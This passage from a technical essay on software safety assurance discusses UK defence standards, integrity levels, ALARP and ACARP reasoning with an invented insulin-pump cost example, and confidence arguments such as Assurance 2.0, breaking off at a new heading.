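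The change on counter-evidence matters more. Under the 2007 requirements, if records from use seem to refute the safety case, the contractor has to find out whether they are right and, if so, fix the system. By 2023 the contractor also has to carry out engineering activities "capable of detecting counter-evidence" before the system goes into service. The ability to detect counter-evidence is a good test of any item of evidence, and bench tests with steady readings would fail it for the insulin pump's sensor loop.

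According to a further note in the 2023 issue, if an accident in service reveals counter-evidence that this search missed, the Ministry regards that as a possible sign that the engineering and safety processes were inadequate, as well as a fault to repair.

The Ministry calls gaps in evidence "shortfalls". If there are any, the contractor's safety case report has to explain why the system should be operated anyway and how the remaining risk will be mitigated. A contractor with no rationale has to raise the matter with the Ministry. This resembles York's treatment of residual assurance deficits, but the safety case clauses do not require a separate confidence argument. A contractor could meet them with the kind of argument that Hawkins and colleagues complained about, which combines safety and confidence.

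### The objective for software

After 2004 the Ministry had no current software standard of its own, so 00-56 had to cover software as well. In 2015 the Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2015), which regulates British military flying, proposed to stop citing Issue 4 of 00-56 as its requirement for safety-related software. It reasoned that a new interim issue of 00-55, together with Issue 5 of 00-56, now gave a clear requirement.

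The new 00-55 covers "programmable elements", meaning software and programmable hardware. The bulletin *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), from the Ministry's procurement arm, DE&S, lists the standard's five objectives. The first four require the contractor to define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards, preserve those requirements as designers break them down into more detailed ones, show that the software meets them, and deal with any other dangerous behaviour. The fifth is that confidence in the other four must be "commensurate to the contribution of the PE to PSS risk", where PE is the programmable element and PSS is the product, service or system that contains it.

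The Standard's approach to confidence is close to the principles of software safety that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly published at York in 2013. They numbered the principle about confidence separately because it applies to all the others. The Standard's approach has the same logic as a separate confidence argument, although the Ministry of Defence does not ask for one.

The fifth objective also differs from the 2007 clauses in that it refers to the software's share of the risk, while they refer to the potential risk of the whole system. If a mechanical stop on the insulin pump's plunger makes a large overdose impossible whatever the software does, the software contributes less to the risk, and the engineers can accept less confidence in it, but they then need more confidence in the mechanical stop.

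In its 2023 guidance the Ministry repeats the objective as Principle 5 and adds a sixth principle, on software that adapts its own behaviour. The guidance also explains how to meet the principles, which is mostly by using civil standards. DE&S's bulletin had named DO-178 and IEC 61508 among the examples. The contractor identifies whatever the chosen standard does not cover, which the Ministry calls the "Military Delta", and adds safety requirements to fill the gap.

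Contractors therefore still rely heavily on integrity levels. A contractor who has to show that confidence in some software matches its contribution to risk will usually point to a level in IEC 61508 or DO-178C. When the evidence falls short, the first remedy the Ministry of Defence lists is raising the level within the chosen standard. The others are testing to more demanding coverage criteria, more independent review, and adding redundancy or diversity so that less depends on the critical part.

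IEC 61508 does not explicitly require a safety case, so the contractor has to build one from the documents that the standard does require. The Ministry considers the simplified methods that IEC 61508 offers for choosing an integrity level, such as risk graphs, unlikely to suit anything except simple, well-understood, low-risk systems.

### Weaver's levels for claims

In his 2003 thesis, Rob Weaver kept levels but tried to make them more useful by attaching them to the claims in the argument. The argument's author gives each claim a safety assurance level to show how much confidence it needs. The levels of lower claims are derived from the level of the claim above, according to how they support it.

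Where the support is linked, each lower claim needs at least the level of the claim above, because the step fails if any of them is false. For example, the claims that each of the pump's five hazards is under control would all inherit the level of the claim that the pump is safe. Where independent items give convergent support, each can have a lower level, since the others make up for its weakness. The author then has to find evidence strong enough for the level of each claim at the bottom of the argument.

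This removes one objection to ordinary integrity levels, because the dose limit and the dose log can be in the same program and still need different amounts of confidence. It also makes the author think about independence where it matters.

Hawkins and Kelly, whose work at York came after Weaver's, do not advocate discrete levels, probably because someone would have to decide what evidence each level requires. One way to do this is to list acceptable techniques for each level, but that brings back the kind of guidance they criticise in IEC 61508. Another is to judge each claim on its merits, but then the reasons for the judgement are more useful to a reviewer than the level number, which doesn't show what kind of doubt remains.

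### What customers gain from levels

Still, a level has practical advantages over a well-reasoned argument. A company bidding for Level A software knows from the start that 71 objectives apply, and can estimate the cost from its last project. An auditor can check the objectives one at a time without deciding whether an argument is convincing. A customer can put "SIL 3" in an invitation to tender instead of describing how much confidence would be enough.

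The Chinook Mark 3 shows what can happen when a contract does not specify the evidence needed to show safety. In 1995 the Ministry ordered eight of the helicopters, which later spent years on the ground. The National Audit Office reported in 2004 that they met the contract, but that the contract had not required the software documentation and code the Ministry needed to show they were safe under British standards.

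Menon and colleagues cite the same helicopter as a project that suffered from the lack of guidance in the goal-based standard. The team could not easily determine the safety of its engine control and cockpit display software. But the helicopter was ordered nine years before the first goal-based issue, so the standard cannot have caused the original problem. The case better shows that customers need to state early what evidence they will want, which they can do with or without integrity levels.

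The Ministry's later changes suggest that vague requirements were a burden. The main change in Part 1 Issue 8 replaced every "should" with "shall", with the stated aim of avoiding commercial ambiguity. Part 2 gained a standard matrix in which the two sides record which clauses apply. Neither change restores the old integrity levels, but both make a goal-based contract easier to price and audit.

Civil aviation offers the best evidence that integrity levels are associated with safe systems. Airliners have relied on software developed to DO-178 and its successors for decades, and accidents in which the software failed to do what its requirements specified are very rare. It is hard to credit the levels alone, because airliners also have backup systems and trained crews, and the industry investigates every accident. There is also no comparison group of airliners with flight control software developed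 only to Level D.

### Why the link to failure rates is missing

The most serious objection to integrity levels is that nobody has shown a link between the listed techniques and how often the software fails. The lists in IEC 61508 reflect what experienced engineers agreed was good practice, which has some value but is not a measurement of the techniques' effect.

At the highest integrity levels, measuring the failure rate before the system enters service is close to impossible. If software fails at a constant rate, the chance of seeing no failures in *t* hours is e^(−rate × *t*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below a given limit, engineers need enough failure-free hours for that chance to drop to 5% at the limit, which is about three divided by the limit. For a function in continuous use, the limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and one in 100 million hours at SIL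 4.

| Level | Failure-free hours needed | With one pump | With 100 pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years | About 4 months |
| SIL 4 | 300 million | About 34,000 years | About 340 years |

A manufacturer could test whether the SIL 1 techniques achieve that level of integrity, but could not do the same for the SIL 4 techniques, which are used where failure would do the most harm. The tests would also have to resemble real use and start again after any change to the software.

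If 100,000 patients wore the pump around the clock, they would accumulate 300 million hours of use in about four months. The manufacturer could then learn something about SIL 4 techniques, provided that people had noticed and reported every failure, but the patients would already have taken the risk.

Integrity levels also depend on the hazard assessment that sets them. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed its unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly. That category allowed the design to rely on a single sensor. Two aircraft crashed and 346 people died. The software did what its requirements specified, so more rigorous coding would not have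 helped. A contractor working to a goal-based standard could have made the same assumption, but would have had to state it in the argument, where a reviewer might have questioned it.

The Ministry's advice to raise the level when evidence falls short has a smaller version of the same problem. Moving the insulin pump's software from Level C to Level A testing would require many more tests and cost much more. It would have found the programmer's mistake about low blood sugar, but it would probably not find the problem in the sensor loop, because a tester could exercise every condition in the loop with readings that settle after a few seconds. The engineers would still have the same deficit at the higher level, and somebody would have to decide whether to accept it.

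## When a remaining deficit may be accepted

British law has long had a test of whether people have done enough to reduce a risk. In 2009, researchers at York adapted it to decide when engineers have sufficiently reduced an assurance deficit.

### The legal test for risks

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces this duty, according to a Gresham College lecture. Engineers usually say that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

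The Court of Appeal had already settled in 1949 what "reasonably practicable" means, after a rock fall in a mine roadway killed a miner named Edwards. The National Coal Board argued that shoring up all its roadways would cost too much. The court held that the Board had to weigh the risk against the cost of preventing it, and could leave the risk in place only if the cost was grossly disproportionate to it. Under the 1974 Act, an employer on trial has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

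HSE's guidance sorts risks into three bands. It regards risks in the top band as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and in 2001 it put the limit at about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. Risks below about 1 in a million are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are ALARP. The Ministry of Defence interprets this as letting a developer rely on up-to-date standards and good practice in the broadly acceptable band, so long as no group or individual faces a relatively high risk. In the middle band, the developer also has to consider further measures.

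Menon, Bloomfield and Clement (2013), in *Interpreting ALARP*, express the cost test as a formula. In slightly rearranged form, let R and C be the risk and cost of the chosen design, and R′ and C′ the risk and cost of a safer alternative. The chosen design is not ALARP if the alternative is cheaper, or if

(R − R′) / (C′ − C)

is greater than an agreed figure. The fraction is the amount of risk that each extra pound removes.

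### From risk to confidence

Catherine Menon, Richard Hawkins and John McDermid adapted this test to uncertainty in the University of York's *Interim Standard of Best Practice on Software* (2009), guidance for people applying Issue 4 of Defence Standard 00-56. Hawkins and Tim Kelly did the same in a paper that year. They called the new test ACARP, for "as confident as reasonably practicable".

Suppose the maker of the insulin pump claims that the pump will kill at most one patient in a million each year. Under ALARP, the maker has to consider whether that figure should be lower, and under ACARP, whether to do more to find out if it is right. Menon and colleagues describe closing an assurance deficit as buying information about the system, and sometimes the information costs more than it is worth.

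To find out how much a deficit matters, they look at the claim and then at the gap:

1. How important is the claim to the safety argument? Some parts of a system do more than others to reduce risk. One example is a voter, a component that compares the outputs of several channels and passes on the one that most of them agree on. If the voter is wrong, the extra channels are useless, so claims about it need more confidence than claims about one channel. Where engineers have already set an integrity requirement according to risk, it can serve as a guide to importance.
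2. How much does the gap reduce confidence in that claim? The missing information might hardly change anybody's mind, or it might be the main thing a sceptic would want to see.

Together, the answers give the impact of the deficit, which falls into one of three bands. The pump examples in this table are illustrations.

| Band | Impact of the deficit | What the developer has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
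| Intolerable | Too high to justify in any circumstances | Reduce it, whatever the cost | Nobody has tested whether the software can command a fatal dose, and nothing else limits the dose |
| Tolerable | Too high to ignore | Reduce it unless the cost is out of proportion to the impact | The sensor loop might not end for some patients, but a timer stops the motor |
| Broadly acceptable | Negligible | Nothing more | Some code has no tests, but it only affects a log that a doctor reads every few months |

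The same kind of deficit can fall in different bands in different systems. The untested code in the dose log would be higher in the table if the pump calculated doses from the log. This is why Menon and colleagues say that nobody can declare a form of argument sufficient for a type of claim in general.

Menon and colleagues copied the structure of ALARP but left out some of its content. They give no boundaries for their bands, whereas HSE attaches numbers to its own, so two engineers could agree about a deficit's impact and still disagree about its band. They also write that a cost must be "out of proportion" to the impact, where the legal test for risks requires gross disproportion. Read literally, ACARP lets a developer stop earlier than ALARP does. Menon and colleagues may not have intended this, since they expect developers to spend more as the impact rises.

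### An invented example

Menon and colleagues say that a formal cost-benefit analysis is possible in theory, though a qualitative judgement will often be more useful. The following example uses invented figures to show what a formal analysis would involve.

A company will sell 200 machines and expects each to run for ten years, a total of 2,000 unit-years of use. In its safety argument, the company claims an accident rate of one in a million per unit-year. An accident would cost £2m. The engineers have not run a particular test, and they judge there is a 5% chance it would show the claim is false. In that case the real rate would be one in 1,000 per unit-year.

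- If the claim is true, the company should expect 0.002 accidents over the life of the machines, at a cost of £4,000.
- If it is false, the company should expect two accidents, at a cost of £4m.
- Weighting these by 95% and 5% gives an expected cost of £203,800, which is £199,800 more than the claim implies.

The gap is therefore worth about £200,000. The expected accident rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 51 in a million, which is about 51 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of this comes from the 5% chance that the claim is false.

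If the missing test costs £30,000, the company should run it. If it costs £5m, which is 25 times what the gap is worth, the company may have a case for leaving it out. A £400,000 test is harder to judge because it costs twice what the gap is worth, which might be "out of proportion" but is hardly grossly so. At the 1983–85 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, HSE suggested that spending up to three times the benefit would be reasonable for risks to workers, and up to ten times for high risks to the public. By either standard, the company would have to run the £400,000 test but not the £5m one.

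The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The test would find the fault.** If it would catch only half of such faults, it is worth £100,000.
- **The company would then fix the fault, and the fix would work.** If managers explain the result away because the project is late, the test is worth nothing. A fix also costs money. With a 5% chance of needing a £1m redesign, the company should take £50,000 off the value of the test.
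- **Nobody would learn of the fault in any other way.** If the company would withdraw the machines after the first accident, it should expect about 0.86 accidents instead of two when the claim is false. The gap is then worth less, though the withdrawal would be expensive too.
- **The loss really is £2m.** That is roughly what British government departments have used as the value of preventing one death. Gresham College's lecture notes that calculated values vary quite widely, and an accident could kill several people.
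- **The deficit is tolerable.** If the accident would kill a member of the public, a rate of one in 1,000 is ten times HSE's limit. Menon and colleagues define an intolerable deficit by its "potential impact". If that means the worst case, the deficit is intolerable and the company cannot use cost as an excuse. If it means the expected rate of 51 in a million, the risk is about half of HSE's limit for the public and the cost test applies.

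The last assumption could decide the case, and Menon and colleagues do not say which reading is right. Assuming the worst case seems too strict as a general rule, since almost any gap could conceal something terrible. But relying on the average is hard to justify when there is a 5% chance of exposing people to ten times the limit. The company would do better to look for a cheaper way to protect people than to argue that £5m is too much.

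### Other ways to close the gap

Running the missing test is only one possible response. Hawkins and colleagues describe changes to the design, the operation, the safety argument or the evidence, each of which would affect a different part of the calculation.

| Response | What the company might do | What the gap is then worth |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design | Add a mechanical limit that keeps the rate to one in 100,000 even if the claim is false | About £1,800 |
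| Change the operation | Allow only a quarter of the planned use | About £50,000 |
| Change the safety argument | Add an independent analysis which, if it goes well, cuts the 5% to 1% | About £40,000 |
| Add evidence | Run the missing test and fix any fault it finds | Nothing, if the assumptions hold |

If the missing test costs £5m and the mechanical limit costs £80,000, the company should fit the limit. The engineers would still not know whether the original claim is true, but the answer would matter much less. A developer who compares the cost of the test only with the cost of doing nothing would miss this option.

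Restricting use looks better than it is because the calculation leaves out the benefit that customers lose. It makes most sense as a temporary measure, for example while the engineers build the mechanical limit. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement think accepting a higher risk for a short time can be reasonable if that lowers the risk over the rest of a system's life. The same reasoning could apply to accepting a deficit, if somebody sets a date for closing it.

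### Who decides, and what they write down

Menon and colleagues treat acceptance as a management decision, taken with advice from safety experts such as an Independent Safety Adviser. If the developers do not expect planned work to justify a deficit, the project enters what they call the containment phase. Managers then have four possible decisions:

- Carry on and add assurance work that was not in the original plan.
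- Carry on without that work because it is not feasible, and manage the risk elsewhere in the system. This needs the cooperation of other developers and approval across the whole system.
- Stop and repeat earlier work until the deficit is smaller, because it could make everything built on top of it worthless.
- End the process, if nobody can find a way to reduce the deficit, and consider changing how or where people will use the software.

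Managers can accept an assurance deficit that the developers have justified, but they cannot leave an unjustified one as it is, even if the project has run out of time.

The record has to include an explicit justification for any deficit that remains, along with the reports on the deficit and the names of the people who decided. Menon and colleagues want the justification to be an argument wherever appropriate, and the Standard of Best Practice includes a GSN pattern for such an argument.

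The invented company would therefore have to record its decision not to run the £5m test, the mechanical limit, the other options it considered, and why the remaining £1,800 is not worth pursuing. It would also help to record who estimated the 5% and why, since that is the figure a later engineer is most likely to question.

### Evidence does not make a machine safer

The most basic objection to ACARP is that a more accurate estimate of a risk does not reduce the risk. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement point out that engineers often do work that raises confidence in a system without changing it. On this view, a company that spends £30,000 on a test has only made itself more confident, when it could have spent the money on a better alarm.

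The example shows when that criticism is right. The test has a 95% chance of passing, which would leave patients or operators exactly as safe as before. It improves safety only in the other 5% of cases, when it fails and the company fixes the fault. A test can therefore reduce the expected number of accidents only if it could fail and somebody would act on the failure.

Managers can use this to check the value of proposed evidence. For example, a successful result from the independent analysis can justify cutting the 5% to 1% only if the analysis has about a 4% chance of finding a fault. If the engineers cannot imagine it finding one, a successful result should not change their estimate. They should not pay for the analysis, because a review that always ends in approval does not improve safety, even if it increases confidence.

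Developers also have other reasons to pay for evidence. A regulator may refuse to approve a machine without it, and the public may reasonably want to know that a nuclear plant is safe, even if it already is. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement note that the nuclear industry has a formal approach to what it calls independent confidence-building measures. But developers should not count evidence bought for these reasons as a reduction in risk.

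### The 5% is a judgement

Nobody measured the 5%. Hawkins and colleagues say that experts have to judge how likely an assertion is to be false. Statistics will rarely replace that judgement because, as Habli, Hawkins and Kelly note, there is a widely accepted limit to what can be shown quantitatively about software. The rate of one in 1,000 is also a guess, and so is the one in a million if it concerns software that nobody has used for long.

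A partial answer is to work out how wrong the guess would have to be to change the decision. The £30,000 test pays for itself if the chance that the claim is false is at least 0.75%. The £5m test would cost more than it is worth even if the company were certain that the claim was false. If the company is willing to spend up to ten times the benefit, it should run the £5m test only when the chance is at least 12.5%. Between 0.75% and 12.5%, it should therefore run the first test and may leave out the second. Engineers who could not justify an estimate of 5% might well be able to justify the claim that the chance is somewhere in that range.

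In the middle cases, if spending of up to three times the benefit is required, the £400,000 test is due at 5% but not at 3%, and no expert can reliably tell 3% from 5%. A precise calculation would hide this uncertainty, so it seems better to record that the decision was close and give the reason for it.

Low estimates are also hard to check. An engineer can avoid the £30,000 test by saying "half a per cent" instead of "five per cent". Both sound small, and hardly anybody has enough experience of comparable claims to judge which is right.

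### Small deficits together

A developer might justify every deficit on its own and still have too little confidence overall. For example, if there are 20 independent deficits, each with a 1% chance of making an important claim false, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of the claims is false.

Menon, Bloomfield and Clement found the same weakness in ALARP arguments. Across several industries, safety cases often claimed that the risk of the whole system was ALARP because the risk from each hazard was, usually without justifying the step. They list circumstances in which the step fails, and some of these apply to deficits too:

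- **Shared costs.** A tool that analyses code might cost £60,000 and close ten deficits worth £15,000 each. It costs four times as much as any one of them is worth, so a developer who considers them separately could reject it ten times. Together they are worth £150,000.
- **Shared safeguards.** A developer might excuse several deficits because a nurse would notice the alarm. If several alarms sound at once, the nurse may not be able to deal with them all.
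- **Separate suppliers.** The software supplier might accept a deficit because the hardware will catch any error, while the hardware supplier accepts one because the software will. Each could have a justification that looks complete to a customer who reads only one of them.

Deficits can also share a cause. Suppose all 20 claims rely on the same table of expected results. There may be only a 1% chance that the table is faulty, but if it is, all the claims would be false together and none could make up for another.

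Hawkins and colleagues had already asked for an overall confidence argument that deals with shared and offsetting deficits. A project team can also apply the cost test there, to groups of deficits that one measure would close. A team that has already justified each deficit separately will be reluctant to do this extra work.

### The developer's thumb on the scale

The company that would pay for the test usually estimates both its cost and how much the deficit matters. It can get the answer it wants without lying. It could describe only the £5m version of a test when a £30,000 version would find most of the same faults, much as the Coal Board talked about the cost of shoring up every roadway. It could also count only the first year's use of its 200 machines, which cuts the value placed on the deficit from £200,000 to £20,000 and makes even the £30,000 test look too expensive.

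Menon and colleagues offer some protection through a written comparison of techniques, a record of who made the decision and advice from the Independent Safety Adviser. But they do not specify whose managers decide. Depending on the project, it could be the contractor's, the Ministry's or both. If the contractor decides alone, these records mainly help investigators afterwards.

Someone outside the company must therefore be able to question the figures. *Sufficient Assurance?* (Spriggs, 2019) offers guidance to the customers, regulators and independent reviewers who judge whether an assurance argument is enough or needs more work. If the developer wants to accept a deficit on grounds of cost, a good reviewer would probably first ask for the cheapest test that could show the claim to be false, and then for the machine's total use over its life.

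### ACARP has no law behind it

An employer who shows that a risk is ALARP has met a legal duty. The 1974 Act contains no similar provision about confidence, and no court decision has defined "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP). The term comes from university guidance that the Ministry of Defence funded. That interim guidance accompanied an issue of Defence Standard 00-56 that the Ministry has since replaced. Menon and colleagues write only that their framework "could be considered" to help establish an ACARP position.

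The idea still has some use. A developer who has to show that a risk is ALARP needs to know what the risk is, and a large gap in the evidence makes that harder to show. The Ministry's 2023 requirement that contractors explain shortfalls in their evidence is also close to the York approach. But the requirement does not guarantee that cost will be an acceptable explanation, so a contractor should settle that with the Ministry before relying on it.

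The case for accepting a deficit because of cost may be weaker still for products sold outside Britain. The European Union's rules for medical devices require manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without harming the balance of benefit and risk, and cost is not part of that definition. The maker of an insulin pump could still use the York method to decide which tests to run first, but it would be unwise to give a European assessor cost as the reason for omitting a test.

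## Objections to a separate argument, and the integrated alternatives

An author following the York approach who accepts a deficit puts the reason for accepting it in the confidence argument, together with the reasons for trusting the tests, the lists and the inferences. Some critics agree that authors should write such reasons down, but would put each one beside the step it supports instead of in a second argument.

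### What supports the confidence argument?

A confidence argument has its own claims, inferences and evidence, so a sceptic can doubt it in the same ways as a safety argument. Suppose the maker of the insulin pump claims that the testers were competent and cites their training certificates. The sceptic can ask whether the certificates are genuine and whether trained testers are always competent. If each answer needs a further confidence argument, the maker will never finish. This is a problem for Hawkins and colleagues, who complained that someone writing a single argument could go on adding material "ad infinitum".

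Their answer is the 2011 stopping rule, which lets the author stop once "no reasonable observer would deny" that the cited document is positive evidence. This ends the regress because the certificates pass that test.

The trouble is how little the author may have shown by then. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, suggest a stricter test, which is to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One of the measures they give for this is

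(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Strong evidence scores close to 1, weak evidence close to 0, and evidence against the claim scores below 0.

Suppose 95% of competent testers and 85% of incompetent ones hold the certificate. The certificates then score 0.10 / 1.80, or about 0.06. Suppose also that an independent engineer checks the table of expected doses and finds no mistakes, which would happen 98% of the time with a correct table and 20% with a faulty one. That check scores 0.78 / 1.18, or about 0.66. The 2011 rule allows the author to stop at either. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend working out the numbers, and think an informal rating of "low", "medium" or "high" brings most of the benefit.

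What a reasonable observer would deny also depends on which questions the observer has thought to ask. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers have thoroughly validated a test oracle against the previous version of a system. Most people would accept this as positive evidence that the oracle is sound. Then somebody asks whether the requirements have changed since, and the answer is "yes, a little". The validation shows nothing about the changed requirements, and without more information about the oracle, Bloomfield and Rushby give the validation zero value as evidence. That seems harsh if most of the requirements are the same, but an author who followed the 2011 rule could have stopped before anybody asked about the changes.

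The rule also applies only to the part of the confidence argument that gives grounds for believing an assertion. It gives no stopping point for the claim that the author has identified the deficits, and it does not cover the inferences within the confidence argument, such as the step from "the testers were competent and followed the plan" to "the results are trustworthy". In the safety argument, that kind of step would have a claim point.

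A defender of the York method can fairly reply that every argument has to stop somewhere. Bloomfield and Rushby stop when the justification is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This criterion is more useful because it excludes doubts that do not matter. For example, if a second team has repeated the pump's tests with the same results, a forged certificate would probably not change anybody's decision. But nobody can observe that no credible doubt remains, so authors who use this criterion will still stop when they can think of no more doubts, which may be too early.

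### Seventy-five claims for 11 goals

Applying the 2011 patterns in full to the published part of the pump argument would produce 75 confidence claims for 11 safety goals, before the author lists any deficits. This total includes nine claims for each of the seven items of context, which may be too many. Three of those items are definitions, and an author might reasonably decide that only the appropriateness of a definition matters. Leaving out the four claims about trustworthiness for each definition reduces the total to 63, which is still nearly six for each safety goal.

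Listing the remaining deficits makes the argument much larger. The patterns have 17 places to list them, one for each inference and two for each item of context. If the author finds two deficits at each place and writes all three claims about each deficit, the argument grows by 102 claims, from 75 to 177.

Hawkins and colleagues never proposed writing all of this for a large system. Many of the boxes are also little more than headings, and a paragraph could cover all nine claims about a simple definition.

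The better reply is that the questions arise whether or not the arguments are separated. Somebody has to consider whether the list of delivery modes is complete, whichever diagram the answer goes in. The 2011 paper claims only that the core safety argument becomes smaller, which is true almost by definition when an author moves material out of it.

### Reports and claims that fit in both arguments

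Some evidence belongs in both arguments. The author cites the pump's test results in the safety argument to support claims about how the pump behaves. Hawkins and colleagues also rely on testing in the confidence argument, to justify accepting possible corruption in the design document. If the engineers change the software and rerun the tests, somebody has to review both uses.

Authors can avoid copying a report or claim by linking to it from both places. Rushby notes that such links turn the argument from a tree into a network, and that authors must then make sure it is not circular.

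A claim such as "all hazards are identified" is harder to place. In the 2011 paper's first small example, it is an assumption in the safety argument. In the pump example, it is a claim in the confidence argument, at ACP.A2. Graydon's reworked version of the pump example makes it a goal in the safety argument. All three placements are defensible, so a reviewer cannot know where to look for the claim.

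The 2011 rule sorts claims by whether they are about the system or about documents, tests and people. Rushby sorts them by what would happen if they were false. If a premise is false, the conclusion no longer follows, whereas if a confidence claim is false, the step still holds but people have less reason to believe its premises.

By Rushby's test, "all hazards are identified" is a premise, although it is about a list. Without it, controlling the five listed hazards does not show that the pump is safe. "The testers were competent" is a confidence claim, because incompetent testers can still get the right results.

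Rushby applies the test to the part of DO-178C, the airliner software standard, that covers whether the software requirements correctly represent the system requirements. He uses two of the seven objectives in this part as premises, namely that the software requirements include everything the system requires and that they include nothing else. He treats the other five as raising confidence, including the objective that the requirements suit the computer that will run the software.

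He illustrates that objective with a Space Shuttle project he worked on. Engineers had spent many months reviewing a new method for choosing which three jets to fire to rotate the Shuttle when they discovered that its old computers could not run the method in the few milliseconds available. The software requirements could have matched the system requirements perfectly and still have been impossible to implement. A project's success can therefore depend on a claim that only raises confidence in one step, which is a reason not to put such claims where few people will read them.

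### Rushby's verdict on claim points

Rushby agrees with Hawkins and colleagues that confidence claims should stay out of the main structure of goals. But he accepts only one of their three types of claim point:

- **Evidence:** he accepts these. Several items of evidence for a claim add up, and claims about the quality of the evidence can add to the total.
- **Context:** he sees no purpose in these, because he agrees with Graydon that context should only explain terms.
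- **Inference:** he thinks these confuse two different things. A claim is true or false, while a justification is a reason for moving from some claims to another. GSN already has an element for justifications, and he would make authors use it at every step.

He also finds the 2011 advice to focus on hazards too specific, because there are other ways to argue that a system is safe.

Rushby's objection to claim points on inferences is correct about the logic, but something like them is still needed. Suppose the justification for a step in the pump argument is "a pump lowers blood sugar too far only by delivering excess insulin". A reviewer who thinks of a patient missing a meal needs a way to challenge that claim, and the author needs a way to answer. A justification in GSN is a short text with no evidence under it, but Rushby's later work with Bloomfield provides a place for both the challenge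 and the answer.

### Side-claims

Adelard's Claims-Argument-Evidence notation is a natural basis for an integrated method. It always puts an "argument" node between a claim and its supporting claims, where the author explains why the step holds. In GSN, an author may connect a goal directly to lower goals without explaining the step. Rushby thinks this is risky because readers will supply different explanations.

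Adelard also developed a small set of standard steps, or blocks. Bloomfield and Rushby use a version with five. The pump examples here are illustrations.

| Block | What the author does | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim over a list | Excess insulin is under control in every delivery mode |
| Substitution | Moves from a claim about one thing to a claim about something equivalent, or to an equivalent claim | What holds for the model of the software holds for the software |
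| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Adequately safe" means fewer than a stated number of overdoses per patient-year |
| Calculation | Works out a value from other values | The delay before the motor stops is the sum of the delays in the sensor, the software and the motor |
| Evidence incorporation | States what the evidence directly shows | The pump gave 5,000 test doses without exceeding the set dose |

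Each block works only under certain conditions, which the author writes beside the step as side-claims. For example, splitting a claim over the delivery modes requires a side-claim that there are no other modes. The claim follows logically from the lower claims and the side-claim together. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, point out that a side-claim is therefore another premise, which authors draw separately because it has a different purpose.

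If nobody can support the side-claim, the claim above it has no support either, however good the evidence about each mode is.

### How Assurance 2.0 deals with doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, builds on these blocks. Its most demanding rule is that reasoning steps should be deductive, whereas the York researchers regard most safety arguments as inductive.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because an author can usually make an inductive step deductive by adding the missing premise. The step from five controlled hazards to a safe pump becomes deductive with a side-claim that the pump has no other hazards and that the five cause no harm in combination. The author is no more certain than before, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that nobody can know that all the hazards have been found. But the doubt is now about a specific claim, and a reviewer can ask for the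 evidence for it. In an early draft, the author can add an unsupported claim that something is missing, as a reminder to return to the step.

They also want authors to distinguish what the evidence measures from what makes it useful. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper, an analyst starts with a test report and claims that a system is reliable because it "passed N tests". The analyst then asks whether an unreliable system could have produced the same evidence. It could, because even a bad system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures. The analyst therefore changes the claim to N successive tests without a failure, and no failures at any other time. In a further step, the analyst infers reliability from that claim, with a side-claim that the statistical model is valid and correctly applied.

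Bloomfield and Rushby then judge confidence in the whole case from three perspectives.

In the positive perspective, reviewers judge whether the argument is sound, which requires them to accept the justification for every step and agree that the evidence is strong enough. The result is yes or no, and any numerical estimate of overall confidence comes only after a yes.

The negative perspective deals with defeaters, which are much like the challenges in Hawkins's 2025 method. On the diagram, a defeater is a red node that points at whatever it challenges. Until it is resolved, the claim it affects and every claim above that one count as unsupported. If the defeater is wrong, a short argument against it restores the claims' support. If it is right, the developers have to change the argument or the system, unless the risk is small enough to accept.

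Defeaters are meant to counter confirmation bias. A stronger measure is to ask another team to write a "countercase", which argues that the system is unsafe and succeeds if it gives one good reason.

The third perspective deals with residual doubts, the defeaters that nobody can remove. For example, a system designed to withstand two faults might one day encounter three. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these doubts into three groups:

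- **Significant:** the risk is too high to accept, so the developers have to deal with it.
- **Minor:** each doubt is acceptable alone, but many of them together might not be. Ten might be acceptable where 100 would not.
- **Negligible:** the risk is acceptable even if there are many such doubts.

The middle group addresses the problem of small deficits adding up. But experts still have to set the limits, as they do with the bands Menon and colleagues proposed.

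Assurance 2.0 also limits the size of the argument, mostly by keeping material out of it. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by the NASA researcher Michael Holloway, in which a father wants a case that his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. Holloway put information about the risks of young drivers into the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists write and review that information separately, as a "theory" of driving safety among young men. The father's argument would then need to show only that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim.

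In the same way, the details of a hazard analysis stay outside the argument. The author cites the resulting list of hazards, with side-claims that a competent team did the analysis and followed accepted practice. A York author would put those claims in the confidence argument. So Assurance 2.0 also separates material, but by field of expertise.

There is little evidence so far about how well the method works. The 2020 paper reports "some success" in training engineers and managers, and the method's use in research projects. The later report describes Clarissa, a prototype program for writing such cases.

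### The contract-based objection

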